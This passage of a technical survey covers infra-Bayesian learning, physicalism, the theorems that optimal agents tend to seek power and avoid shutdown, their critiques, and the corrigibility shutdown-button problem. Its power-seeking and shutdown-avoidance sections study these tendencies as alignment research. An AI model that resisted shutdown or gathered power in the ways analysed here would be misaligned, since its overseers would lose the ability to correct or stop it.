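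In their AI disclosure, Kosoy and Pathak write that they proved the T^(2/3) bound and the NP-hardness results mostly themselves, with some help from GPT in finding literature. They then gave their accumulated notes and observations to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T. This was a clear target because Kosoy had already reached √T without a limit on computing time, and the lower bound ruled out anything much better. AI models also drafted the appendix proofs from the authors' notes, over many rounds of revision.

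### Similar games that are NP-hard

Small changes to the game can make efficient learning impossible, unless every problem in NP has a randomised polynomial-time algorithm.

| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints | Efficient learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear in arm and outcome together | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | The same | Yes, with a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits that plays only the corners |
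| Ball | Simplex | The same | NP-hard |
| Polytope, such as a cube | Ball | The same | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | May contain products of arm and outcome coordinates | NP-hard |

In the three hard cases, even planning (finding the arm with the best guarantee when the hypothesis is known) is hard. For example, when the arms form a cube, its corners can represent the ways of dividing a network's nodes into two groups. The best corner then represents the division that cuts the most links, and finding it is a standard NP-hard problem.

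An efficient learner would also give an efficient planner. The planner runs the learner against the known hypothesis, gives it nearly the worst outcome the hypothesis allows in every round, and then picks the arm the learner chose in a random round. If the learner's average regret is small, that arm is probably close to the best.

Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. Suppose each arm is a group of k people out of n, and each hypothesis corresponds to one such group. The best arm under a hypothesis is the corresponding group, so planning is trivial. In every round, the adversary shows the learner the same complete record of who knows whom, and the reward is the fraction of pairs in the chosen group who know each other.

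If some k people all know each other, the record fits the hypothesis for that group, and this hypothesis guarantees a reward of 1. For k = 10, choosing a group with even one pair of strangers loses at least 1/45 per round. A learner with low regret must therefore find a group without strangers, which is the NP-hard clique problem. The first outcome contains all the data the learner will ever get, so the only difficulty is searching for the group.

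These results show that each wider family contains hard cases. Other families could still have efficient learners, provided that some structure keeps both planning and search manageable.

### Infra-Bayesian agents and traps

Infra-Bayesianism applies worst-case reasoning to whole histories, which makes updating on observations harder. Suppose an agent's credal set contains two distributions, P and Q, and a fair coin decides what happens next. On tails, the agent earns 1 under P and 0 under Q. On heads, it chooses between a bet, worth 0.2 under P and 0.8 under Q, and a sure 0.4. Before the toss, planning to bet guarantees an expected payoff of min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4, while planning on the sure amount guarantees only min(0.7, 0.2) = 0.2. But if the agent sees heads and conditions P and Q on it, the bet guarantees 0.2 and the sure amount 0.4, so the agent abandons its plan.

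The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by attaching to each distribution a number equal to what the agent would have earned on the branches it has ruled out. In the example, the number is 0.5 for P and 0 for Q, and the agent still prefers the bet.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent that works this way. In the bandit with ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, it always pulls the second arm. A Bayesian agent with an unlucky prior may pull the first, though one with a uniform prior also picks the second. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an extra $1 behind. The agent left the dollar when the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is optimal, but it knew the rules and payoffs in advance, so it had nothing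 to learn.

In another test, the better of two arms could carry a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds carried this risk, a Bayesian agent whose prior put that share at 1% suffered the loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds carried the risk, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that their regret bounds still grow linearly with time.

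The risky arm is called a trap, but an agent that pulls it can still choose the other arm in the next round. In Kosoy's traps, a wrong action permanently removes the good options. Robust bandits exclude such traps, because h*(x) does not depend on the past and v(h*) remains available in every round. In Appel and Kosoy's Markov decision processes, each episode starts afresh, so a mistake does not carry over to the next.

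Credal sets do not solve the problem for a single unbroken history. If Kosoy's two trap environments are separate hypotheses, every learner still has regret of at least T/2 in one of them. Putting both into a single credal set lowers the best guarantee to 1/2 per round, which an agent achieves by tossing a coin to choose its first action. That agent has zero regret only because its regret is measured against this lower guarantee.

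### What remains open

Some of the gaps are between the exponents in upper and lower regret bounds. Kosoy's 2024 lower bounds show that regret in the linear game must depend on Z, s and R. Appel and Kosoy closed the gap in the power of Z, and one can ask whether the powers of 1/s and R are the smallest possible. In their general setting, a coefficient that shrinks like √ε gives an upper bound on regret of about T^(3/4), apart from estimation errors, but a lower bound of only about T^(1/2). "Some class with such a coefficient forces every learner to have regret of at least T^(3/4), up to logarithms" is a closed statement, and formalizing it would require defining credal sets, adversaries and the distance D.

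Appel and Kosoy also ask for a polynomial-time learner for their Markov decision processes whose regret is √T times a polynomial in L, S and A. An earlier algorithm achieves such a bound if the learner can see the adversary's choices, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural. An algorithm with a proof would settle the question positively. A negative answer would probably have to assume something like P ≠ NP, as Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results do. This problem is precisely stated, but for the 2025 setting as a whole, someone would first have to specify which classes of hypotheses the learner must handle and how it receives them.

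Kosoy and Pathak ask whether some set of "natural oracles", in addition to one that solves planning, would guarantee an efficient learner. The problem is to define "natural", because without a definition, an oracle that outputs the next arm a good learner would pull is a trivial answer.

Determining which infra-Bayesian hypothesis classes are learnable in general also requires defining "learnable". The decision-estimation coefficient applies to games that restart after every round or episode. For histories without restarts, the definition still has to specify what a learner should achieve when traps make low regret impossible, and which risks it may take to learn more. With those choices made, "this class is learnable" would have a precise meaning for any particular class.

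## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and its open conjectures

Infra-Bayesian agents can leave parts of the world unspecified, but the hypotheses described so far concern only an agent's own actions and observations. The laws of physics are not stated in those terms, so a robot's hypothesis that uses them to predict its camera image must also contain a bridge rule, which locates the robot in the universe and translates particles and fields into pixel values. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel call agents that reason this way Cartesian, and argue that the agents' privileged point of view distorts their beliefs.

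"All pixels are black" is a simple event for a Cartesian agent. "The usual physics, until all pixels go black, and then something else" is therefore hardly more complicated than the usual physics, and an agent with a simplicity prior has to take seriously the idea that a towel over the camera would change the laws of nature. Such an agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't give a theory such as evolution credit for explaining how the agent came about. Someone in another possible universe could also manipulate the agent by simulating it in a way that needs only a very simple bridge rule. The agent would then become confident that it was in the simulation, and might take an irreversible action that suited the simulator.

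### Beliefs about programs as well as physics

Kosoy and Appel replace actions and observations with two finite sets, Γ and Φ. Γ contains the possible computational universes, each of which assigns an output to every program on some list. Only one of them is correct, but the agent may not know which because it has not run all the programs. Φ contains the possible states of the physical universe. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one might use arrangements of atoms and another arrangements of fields.

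A weighting assigns pairs (y, x), with y in Γ and x in Φ, non-negative weights that add up to at most 1. A physicalist hypothesis Θ is a credal set over these pairs, together with every weighting obtained by lowering some of the probabilities in one of its distributions.

The framework describes which programs the universe runs using α, a subset of Γ that contains every computational universe the physical facts leave open. Marcus Ogren gives the example of 7 × 9 in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). If every member of α assigns it the answer 63, the universe has computed it somewhere. If members of α assign different answers, nothing physical depends on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

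The bridge transform turns Θ into a set Br(Θ) of weightings on triples (y, α, x). A weighting ω belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

- **Consistency.** ω gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α.
- **Free replacement.** Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The resulting weighting on pairs must belong to Θ.

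Free replacement means that if nothing physical depends on a program's output, changing the output gives another possibility that Θ allows.

### A lamp and one program

In a toy example, the universe has one lamp, which is on or off, and one program, which outputs 0 or 1. The agent does not assign probabilities to the program's outputs. It believes that the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0.

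Let m be the weight that ω gives to the lamp being on while the program does not run (α = {0, 1}). If s sends both outputs to 0, free replacement moves all of m to the pair (0, on), whose weight is at most 0.2. If s sends both outputs to 1, the limit is 0.9. So m is at most 0.2. By the same argument, the weight on the lamp being off while the program does not run is at most 0.1, the smaller of 0.8 and 0.1. The probability that the universe does not run the program is therefore at most 0.3. In the remaining 0.7, the lamp copies the output.

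Kosoy and Appel prove the general rule for one program with two outputs. The maximum probability that the program does not run is 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states, the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. The program certainly runs if the lamp always copies its output (d = 1), and need not run if the lamp ignores it (d = 0).

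The argument depends on credal sets. Suppose the agent instead gave each output a probability of exactly ½. If a distribution in Br(Θ) gave any weight to the output being 1 while the program does not run, free replacement could move that weight to output 0, raising the probability of output 0 above ½. Θ contains no such distribution, so the agent would have to conclude that the program runs, whatever the lamp does.

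### Policies and losses

The agent's own source code is among the programs. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the pairs (y, α) in which its code follows that policy on every real history. A history is real if it is consistent with y and the universe has run the agent's code on every earlier stage of it. Without this restriction, the agent would be responsible for copies of itself with false memories, and it could not learn because it could not trust its memory. The policy's loss is the highest expected value of a loss function L(y, α) over the remaining possibilities.

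L does not depend on the physical state x, because Kosoy and Appel hold that value belongs to computations. An agent that wants diamonds cares whether the universe runs computations that simulate diamonds, according to a chosen theory of physics. Ogren points out that all physicalist agents' loss functions have the same domain, which makes it easy to define when two agents with different sensors share a goal. To check the framework against ordinary reinforcement learning, Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent's physicalist loss equals its Cartesian loss if the agent has a clear boundary, cares only about its own experience and runs only on the history that actually occurs.

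### Why running more can never be worse

If ω belongs to Br(Θ), then replacing α in one of its triples with a smaller set that still contains y gives another weighting in Br(Θ). This is because consistency still holds, the smaller set can only cause more deletions under free replacement, and Θ allows lower weights. An agent can therefore establish that the universe runs a program, but can never establish that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel wanted this property because a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on further programs.

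But an agent that prepares for the worst case then has limits on what it can value. The worst case can always shrink α to whichever smaller set has the highest loss. The worst expected loss over Br(Θ) is therefore the same for L as for

L_max(y, α) = max of L(y, β) over all β ⊆ α that contain y.

L_max never decreases as α grows, and α grows when the universe runs fewer computations. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that no loss function decrease as α grows, which they call the monotonicity principle. Roughly, under this principle it is better for the universe to run more computations.

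Suppose the program in the lamp universe simulates a person in agony, and the loss is 10 if the universe runs it and 0 if it does not. If the lamp copies the program's output, the loss is 10. If the lamp ignores the output, the program might still run somewhere, so the worst-case loss is also 10. Now suppose the program simulates a happy person, and the loss is 10 only if it does not run. The loss is then 0 if the lamp copies the output, and the worst-case loss is 10 if the lamp ignores it. The agent therefore prefers the lamp that copies the output when it wants the simulation to run, but has no reason to prefer either lamp when it wants to avoid the simulation.

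For an agent that cares only about its own experience, death must be the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself can never do harm. No world can be worse than nothing, though Kosoy and Appel concede that people can imagine worlds they would call worse. One explanation they suggest is that humans are not perfect physicalists. Another is that nobody can be certain death is the end, so a preference for death over some lives might reflect beliefs about what could follow it.

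They also argue that an AI with such values might do little damage in practice, since a choice between extinction and something worse would arise only after a disaster. Their own counterexample is an AI that must compromise between several users. It might create a separate world for each user and overlook atrocities against a copy of Bob in Alice's world.

### What Ogren's version repairs and gives up

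Ogren credits Kosoy with the mathematics of his replacement, the conservative bridge transform. The transform starts from the maximal members of Br(Θ), those that would leave the set if any α were enlarged or any weight added. It then adds the weightings that free replacement produces from them, along with mixtures, limits and lower weights. If the lamp ignores the program, the agent now concludes that the program does not run. In the agony example, the losses become 10 for the copying lamp and 0 for the other, so the agent prefers the lamp that does not run the simulation. A selfish agent with several copies can also care about all of them, whereas under the original version it considered only the best-off copy.

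Ogren also defines the new transform's possible results directly. If we ignore the physical state, they are the closed convex sets of weightings on pairs (y, α) that satisfy consistency, allow lower weights and still contain every weighting that free replacement produces. He calls these sets computationalist hypotheses. He proves that the conservative transform can produce all of them, including those in which certain programs do not run, and that it leaves each one unchanged.

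However, the new transform lacks a useful property of the original: if Θ₁ is a subset of Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) is a subset of Br(Θ₂), so learning more never adds a possibility. Ogren gives a counterexample for the conservative version, restated here with a lamp that is always off. An agent that knows nothing about the program's output concludes that the program does not run, but an agent that knows the output is 1 concludes that it does, because free replacement rules out certainty about a program that has not run. Knowing the output therefore adds a possibility that the ignorant agent had excluded, and in the agony example it raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 10.

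The example may be misleading because its model contains only a lamp and leaves out the memory of an agent that knows the output, which does physically depend on that output. Even so, adding the memory does not restore the property. When Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021, they expected it to "spoil ability to learn in some way". Ogren could not test this in the post because regret had still not been defined for physicalist agents.

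Some earlier results also need new proofs. Gergely Szűcs's *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* interprets quantum theory in terms of which computations the universe runs. Ogren notes that several of its proofs use monotonicity.

In a note added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy renames the framework Formal Computational Realism without changing its definitions. The new name suits both versions because the agent uses Φ only to work out which programs run and then discards it, and computationalist hypotheses do not mention Φ at all.

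### What Physicalist Superimitation would need

Kosoy's main proposed use for the framework is an alignment protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, which she has since renamed Computational Superimitation. The AI would pursue the same goals as its user, but more effectively. For each hypothesis in its prior, it would:

1. use the bridge transform to find which programs the universe runs, and a measure of agency to find which of them are agents
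2. identify the user as the agent in a short causal loop with the AI just after it starts, and discard the hypothesis if there is no such agent or more than one
3. infer the user's utility function from the user's program as it was before the AI could influence it.

The AI would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility over all remaining hypotheses. Kosoy calls the AI aligned if it approximately maximises the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. The protocol is still informal, and proving that it meets this standard would require at least four results.

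The measure of agency has to identify the user, rather than part of the user or some other program running nearby. Kosoy has proposed a measure for Cartesian agents, but the protocol may need one for physicalist agents, depending on which kind humans are.

The user's program also has to determine the utility function closely enough. Kosoy's first conjecture of this kind was false as stated, and even a corrected version might apply only to perfect agents, whom no AI could improve on. For real users, a theorem would have to show that the AI's greater ability outweighs its errors about what they want.

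The AI must also avoid beliefs the user would reject, such as the belief that a hostile simulator controls its world. Kosoy hopes to prevent this with the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which states that two physicalist agents in the same universe with similar priors and mostly shared evidence "will converge to similar posteriors". Two Cartesian agents, Alice and Bob, may fail to agree because Alice may believe in simulators interested in her, and Bob in simulators interested in him. But if Alice observes Bob closely, a convincing simulation of her surroundings has to run Bob too. A physicalist Bob would then also expect to find himself in that simulation, so he and Alice should give the simulation hypothesis about the same probability. This argument fails if a crude imitation of Bob, which he would not recognise as himself, is enough to fool Alice.

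Finally, a practical algorithm has to approximate the protocol in a world that contains traps. Evidence could make up for differences between the AI's prior and the user's, but with traps, the AI may do irreparable harm before it has that evidence.

### Conjectures and open questions

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Is the conservative bridge transform continuous on finite sets, as the original is? | Closed statement |
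| Does a given theorem of Szűcs's still hold with the conservative transform? | A closed statement for each theorem, once restated for the new transform |
| Is there no upper limit to physicalist intelligence? | Closed once someone defines the version with an infinite time horizon |
| Is there only one transform with all the properties a bridge transform should have? | Definition problem: which properties? |
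| Can a physicalist agent achieve low regret if a cheap experiment reveals the true hypothesis? | Definition problem: what is regret? |
| Is the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture true? | Definition problem: what are "posteriors", and when are they "similar"? |
| What do the formulas of higher-order infra-Bayesian logic mean? | Definition problem |
| Do noisy players with finite memory learn to cooperate in repeated games? | Nearly closed: the class of games and strategies needs fixing |

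Kosoy and Appel measure an agent's physicalist intelligence by the probability that a random policy does at least as well. The score is in bits, so a score of 10 means that this probability is 1 in 1,024. With a finite time horizon there are finitely many policies, so the score has a maximum if each policy has a positive probability. With an infinite horizon, Kosoy and Appel expect arbitrarily high scores to be possible, because an agent could read its own source code and search for a policy as close to optimal as its designer wished.

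The uniqueness question needs a carefully chosen list of properties. One possible rule says that the universe runs every program, which sets α = {y} in every triple. Like the original transform, this rule leaves the beliefs about y and x unchanged, never adds possibilities when the agent learns more, and gives the same result when applied twice. A list with only these properties would therefore admit this rule, which makes it pointless to ask what the universe runs. Adding the total variation formula from the lamp example to the list would exclude the rule.

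Learnability guarantees usually compare an agent with the best policy in the true universe, which is too demanding because physical experiments can lead the agent into traps. Kosoy suggests focusing on what an agent can learn about programs, since running most of them does no lasting harm. An agent that learned enough mathematics this way could approximate the best plan under its prior over physical universes, and the guarantee would compare the agent with that plan instead. It would also have to specify which computations are safe to run, especially for an agent that regards some simulations as harmful in themselves.

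A simplicity prior over hypotheses needs a language for measuring simplicity, and infra-Bayesian logic is one candidate. A predicate in ordinary logic corresponds to the set of things it is true of, whereas in infra-Bayesian logic it corresponds to an infradistribution, a generalised credal set. The first-order version, where variables range over objects, has a full semantics. Kosoy finds the higher-order version, where variables can also range over predicates, more natural for describing environments, but technical difficulties have left its semantics incomplete. She also sees hints that the propositional version may be easier to compute with than classical propositional logic, where deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-hard. The claim that the corresponding problem for infra-Bayesian formulas is in P would become a closed statement once someone specified that problem.

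Kosoy also wants to show that several learning agents reach Pareto-efficient outcomes, where no alternative is better for one agent without being worse for another. This is easiest to show for exact copies in different roles. Each copy can treat the others as predictors of its own policy, and the best policy then maximises a weighted sum of the payoffs to all the roles. For agents that are only similar, the result would depend on a definition of similarity.

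For agents that are not copies, she conjectures that in any repeated game where the strategies are finite-state machines with enough states, noisy players end up at efficient outcomes. These players choose each strategy with a probability that grows exponentially with its total payoff. The noise must be large compared with the payoff of one round but small compared with the gains from long cooperation.

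The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this might be true. In each round, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The game lasts 1,000 rounds, and a noisy player is e times as likely to choose a strategy that scores 10 points more. For simplicity, the players have only two strategies, "always defect" and "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Against a constant defector, tit for tat scores 999 and defection scores 1,000, so a noisy player chooses them almost equally often. Against an opponent who is equally likely to use either strategy, tit for tat scores about 1,500 on average and defection about 1,000, so the player is roughly e⁵⁰ times as likely to choose tit for tat. Permanent defection is therefore unstable. Kosoy leaves open whether the number of states needs a limit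 and whether the conjecture extends to games whose state changes at random.

In a later review of the agenda, she describes infra-Bayesian haggling, which Hanna Gabor developed, as the most promising direction for systems with several agents. Haggling is part of the agenda's attempt to derive cooperation from learning theory without first deriving classical game theory.

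## Theorems on when agents tend to seek power

An agent that falls into one of Kosoy's traps loses options. Whether those options were good depends on the agent's goal, but an agent that chooses well never does worse by having more options, so agents with very different goals have a reason to keep their options open. In 2012 Nick Bostrom stated a broader version of this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain means, such as survival and resources, would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

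Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments for instrumental convergence need an account of what it means to promote a goal. The mathematical versions have one, since they measure success by expected reward.

### Four assignments out of six

Suppose an agent can go left, to a single end state L, or right, to a fork where it chooses between end states A and B. It stays in an end state forever and cares only about its average reward per round. If the three end states have the rewards 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible assignments. Going left is best in the two that give L the 10, and going right is best in the other four.

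The same count follows from swapping rewards, which is how the general proofs work. If left is best under an assignment, swapping the rewards of L and A makes right best, and so does swapping those of L and B. The two assignments that favour left therefore produce four different assignments that favour right.

### Power, and what counts as "most"

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved theorems of this kind for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. They define the power of a state s as

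POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and V(s, γ) is the highest expected total reward any policy achieves from s, with a reward t rounds ahead weighted by γᵗ. The formula subtracts R(s) because an agent already in s has no control over that reward, and the factor in front turns the total into an average. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Then L has power 1/2, the expected value of one draw, and the fork has power 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

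Power depends on the distribution of rewards. If only L ever carries a reward, L has more power than the fork. Turner and colleagues therefore take any distribution and consider every version of it made by permuting which states get which rewards. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting distribution, at least as many of these versions strictly satisfy the claim as strictly satisfy its opposite. Every version counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to choose it. The starting distribution can be a single reward function, as in the example with 10, 5 and 0.

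The theorems also assume a symmetry in the environment. Following a policy from a given state produces a list of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. State s contains a copy of s′ if swapping some pairs of states turns every list available from s′ into one available from s. Then s has at least as much power as s′ for most reward functions, at every discount rate.

This condition excludes the fork. An agent in L spends every round in L, while an agent at the fork spends one round there before reaching A or B, so no swap makes the lists match. The fork still has more power for most reward functions, but proving this requires a different theorem, which applies to patient agents, who care only about average reward. It compares only the states in which they finally settle, so swapping L and A is enough.

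For such agents, most reward functions also make it optimal to avoid any given final state, provided that at least one other exists. If being switched off is a final state, and avoiding it leaves other final states within reach, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions over final states make it optimal to escape the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

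The most powerful state is not always the best one to enter. Suppose a building has a north room with one exit, C, and a corridor to an east room with two exits, A and B. Only the exits carry rewards, again drawn independently from between 0 and 1. A very patient agent in the north room can use any of the three exits, so its power there is close to 3/4, against 2/3 in the east room. From the entrance, going north is best only if C has the highest reward, which happens about one time in three. The other two times, the north room is a detour. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same four numbers to show that it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek power.

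### Agents that do not optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. The table applies six rules to the six assignments of 10, 5 and 0. A rule "favours right" if an agent using it is more likely to end in A or B than in L.

| Rule for choosing an end state | Favours right | Favours left | No preference |
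|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Random, with probability proportional to e^reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Random among those with a reward of at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always L | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Every rule except the last favours right at least twice as often as left. What these five have in common is that they are retargetable. Let θ be whatever input steers the procedure, such as a reward function. The procedure is n-fold retargetable from a set of outcomes X to a set Y if there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

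- Each permutation turns any θ that favours X into one that favours Y.
- The permuted inputs are among those the procedure allows.
- All the permuted inputs are different from one another.

Among the permuted versions of any θ, at least n times as many then favour Y as favour X. The proof repeats the count from the first example, with n swaps instead of two. The result also settles the first paper's question of whether more symmetries guarantee a stronger tendency. For example, if going right leads to 500 separate copies of what is available on the left, right is favoured at least 500 times as often as left.

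Weak learning algorithms can fail to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, does not learn to leave the first room whatever the items are worth, so changing their values cannot make it go elsewhere. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would stay in the first room, where there is a key, only if a key were worth more than a sword. Swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach many different tasks.

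### Does the count apply to trained systems?

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that facts about permuted goals reveal little about a particular agent. Suppose a man can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to permute the four values, 18 give a crime the highest value. Adding more possible crimes would raise that share without making him any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing and character shaped his values, which were not assigned at random.

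Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. Their theorems do not measure how hard it is. Suppose a program can quit at any of a million steps and gets a reward for quitting at only one of them. A designer who wants it to quit at step 436 can put the reward there, even though nearly every permutation of that reward function favours continuing past that step. The number of permutations that favour continuing matters if training picks goals somewhat blindly, and whether it does is an empirical question.

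The result also depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose we split L into three end states that differ in the number shown on the switched-off agent's screen. Left now leads to three of the five end states and is best in 72 of 120 assignments. Thorstad makes this point with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If the number of states predicts behaviour, designers can keep agents out of trouble by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states alike, the number of states is a poor guide to whether it would resist being switched off. One could fix this by counting only differences that the agent's goals could plausibly depend on, but someone would have to specify those differences.

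If goals may depend on the agent's actions as well as on where it ends up, the tendency to seek power can disappear. Suppose the agent chooses left or right in each of ten rounds, even after it reaches an end state, where its actions have no effect. Then 2⁹ = 512 sequences of actions start with left and 512 start with right. If every sequence has a different value, each first action is best in exactly half of the permutations of those values among the sequences.

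Thorstad's remaining objection is that "power" in these theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save whales can seek power in that sense without harming anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but the theorems do not establish this. Thorstad adds that an agent might value its options, as people do, without valuing them enough to disempower humanity.

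Turner later argued, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), that trained agents do not generally optimise reward. During training, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish may become better at recognising and seeking rubbish without ever pursuing reward. A theorem about optimal policies for a reward function therefore may not describe an agent trained with that function. Turner has since said that the first paper makes this mistake, and that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He still finds the theorems informative about agents that choose plans by their outcomes, such as how many diamonds a plan would produce.

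This criticism applies less to the 2022 theorem because θ can be any input to a training process, and the agent need not optimise it. The theorem does require that permuting the rewards used in training changes the trained agent's behaviour in a particular way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that it often would, by analogy with how altering the reward circuitry in a person's brain would change their priorities.

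### What random desires favour

An agent with random goals might not favour everything on Bostrom's list. *Instrumental divergence* (Gallow, 2024) uses decision theory to work out what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. One bias it finds is towards choices that leave less to chance. For example, if the agent can have A, B or a coin toss between them, the toss is never strictly the best of the three, because its value is the average of the other two.

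Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's own desires, in line with Bostrom's conjecture. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so does not fail to take the means to a goal it still holds. The bias could still arise in agents that score a proposed self-modification by their present utility function, like those in Demski and colleagues' work on trust. Such an agent would usually expect a change of goal to lead to worse results by that function.

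There is also some bias towards keeping options open, but Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that it need not lead an agent to disempower people. A world with fewer people to interact with may offer fewer options, and a bias towards having options is weaker than a bias towards making them as secure as possible.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines three strengths of instrumental convergence and proves that no convergent goal, including power, ranks all the options an agent might face. For example, if one door leads to A or B and another leads to C or D, some goals favour the first door and others the second, and neither door offers more power in a sense that makes it the better choice for every goal. But a door that leads to every possible outcome is at least as good as any other for every goal. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more predictive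 when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

### What a prover could take

The retargetability theorem would be easy to formalize. By this theorem, if n permutations send a finite set X to n disjoint subsets of Y, then Y has at least n times as many members as X. Mathlib already has permutations and orbits (an object's orbit is the set of its permuted versions). The theorems about power need more setup, including policies, discounted visits to states and, for patient agents, limits as γ approaches 1.

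Turner and colleagues ask what happens when two sets of options are only "almost similar". Suppose the fork is slightly faulty, so that an agent that picks A ends up in B 1% of the time, and vice versa. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, going right is still better in four of the six reward assignments. With 10, 9.95 and 0, it is better in only two, because a 99% chance of 10 is worth 9.9, which is less than a certain 9.95. The exact theorem therefore does not extend unchanged to nearly symmetric environments.

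A weaker version does hold. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose a swap of states matches each of left's options to one of right's, with an error in probability of at most ε. If left is better than right by more than 2ε, the swap makes right strictly better, because the error changes the value of each side by at most ε. The number of permutations that favour right is therefore at least the number that favour left by more than 2ε. Determining whether ε is small in environments that matter requires a model of those environments.

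For learning algorithms, Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a procedure converges to one with a tendency of this kind, it has the same tendency after finitely many steps, under "rather mild conditions". Some conditions are necessary. Suppose a procedure goes left with probability ½ + 1/t after t steps, whatever its input. In the limit it has no preference, which satisfies the definition of "most" because no input favours either side, but at every finite step it favours left. If there are finitely many inputs and the limit has no ties, the conjecture is true, because every preference in the limit eventually appears and stays. With infinitely many inputs, the preferences may be arbitrarily weak, so there may be no number of steps that is enough for all of them. A prover could settle any particular version, but someone has to find conditions that real learning algorithms meet.

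A similar problem arises in partially observable environments with infinitely many states, where Turner and Tadepalli do not yet see how to apply the counting theorem. The theorem does not require the agent to see the whole state, and they apply it to rewards that depend on what appears on the screen in Montezuma's Revenge. Proposing a symmetry condition for the infinite-state environments is a definition problem, and checking that the condition implies a tendency would be a closed problem.

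The claim that matters most for safety, that real training will tend to produce agents that seek power over people, has no agreed formal statement. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár studied trained agents in a 2023 follow-up, but a statement about actual training would have to specify which rewards developers might use and how likely each is, how a reward function shapes the resulting agent, and which outcomes count as power over people. Defining power over people requires a model with at least two agents, because power in the original theorems measures only what one agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when one agent's power-seeking would disempower others.

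## Impossibility theorems about agents that accept shutdown

The power-seeking theorems count how many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. A designer needs only one agent that accepts it, and can choose that agent's preferences with this in mind. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether any choice works. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its programmers try to correct it, and they studied the simplest correction, a shutdown button. The programmers have a utility function N for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, S, that rewards shutting down safely. They want to combine the two so that:

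1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds successors and subsystems only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises N.

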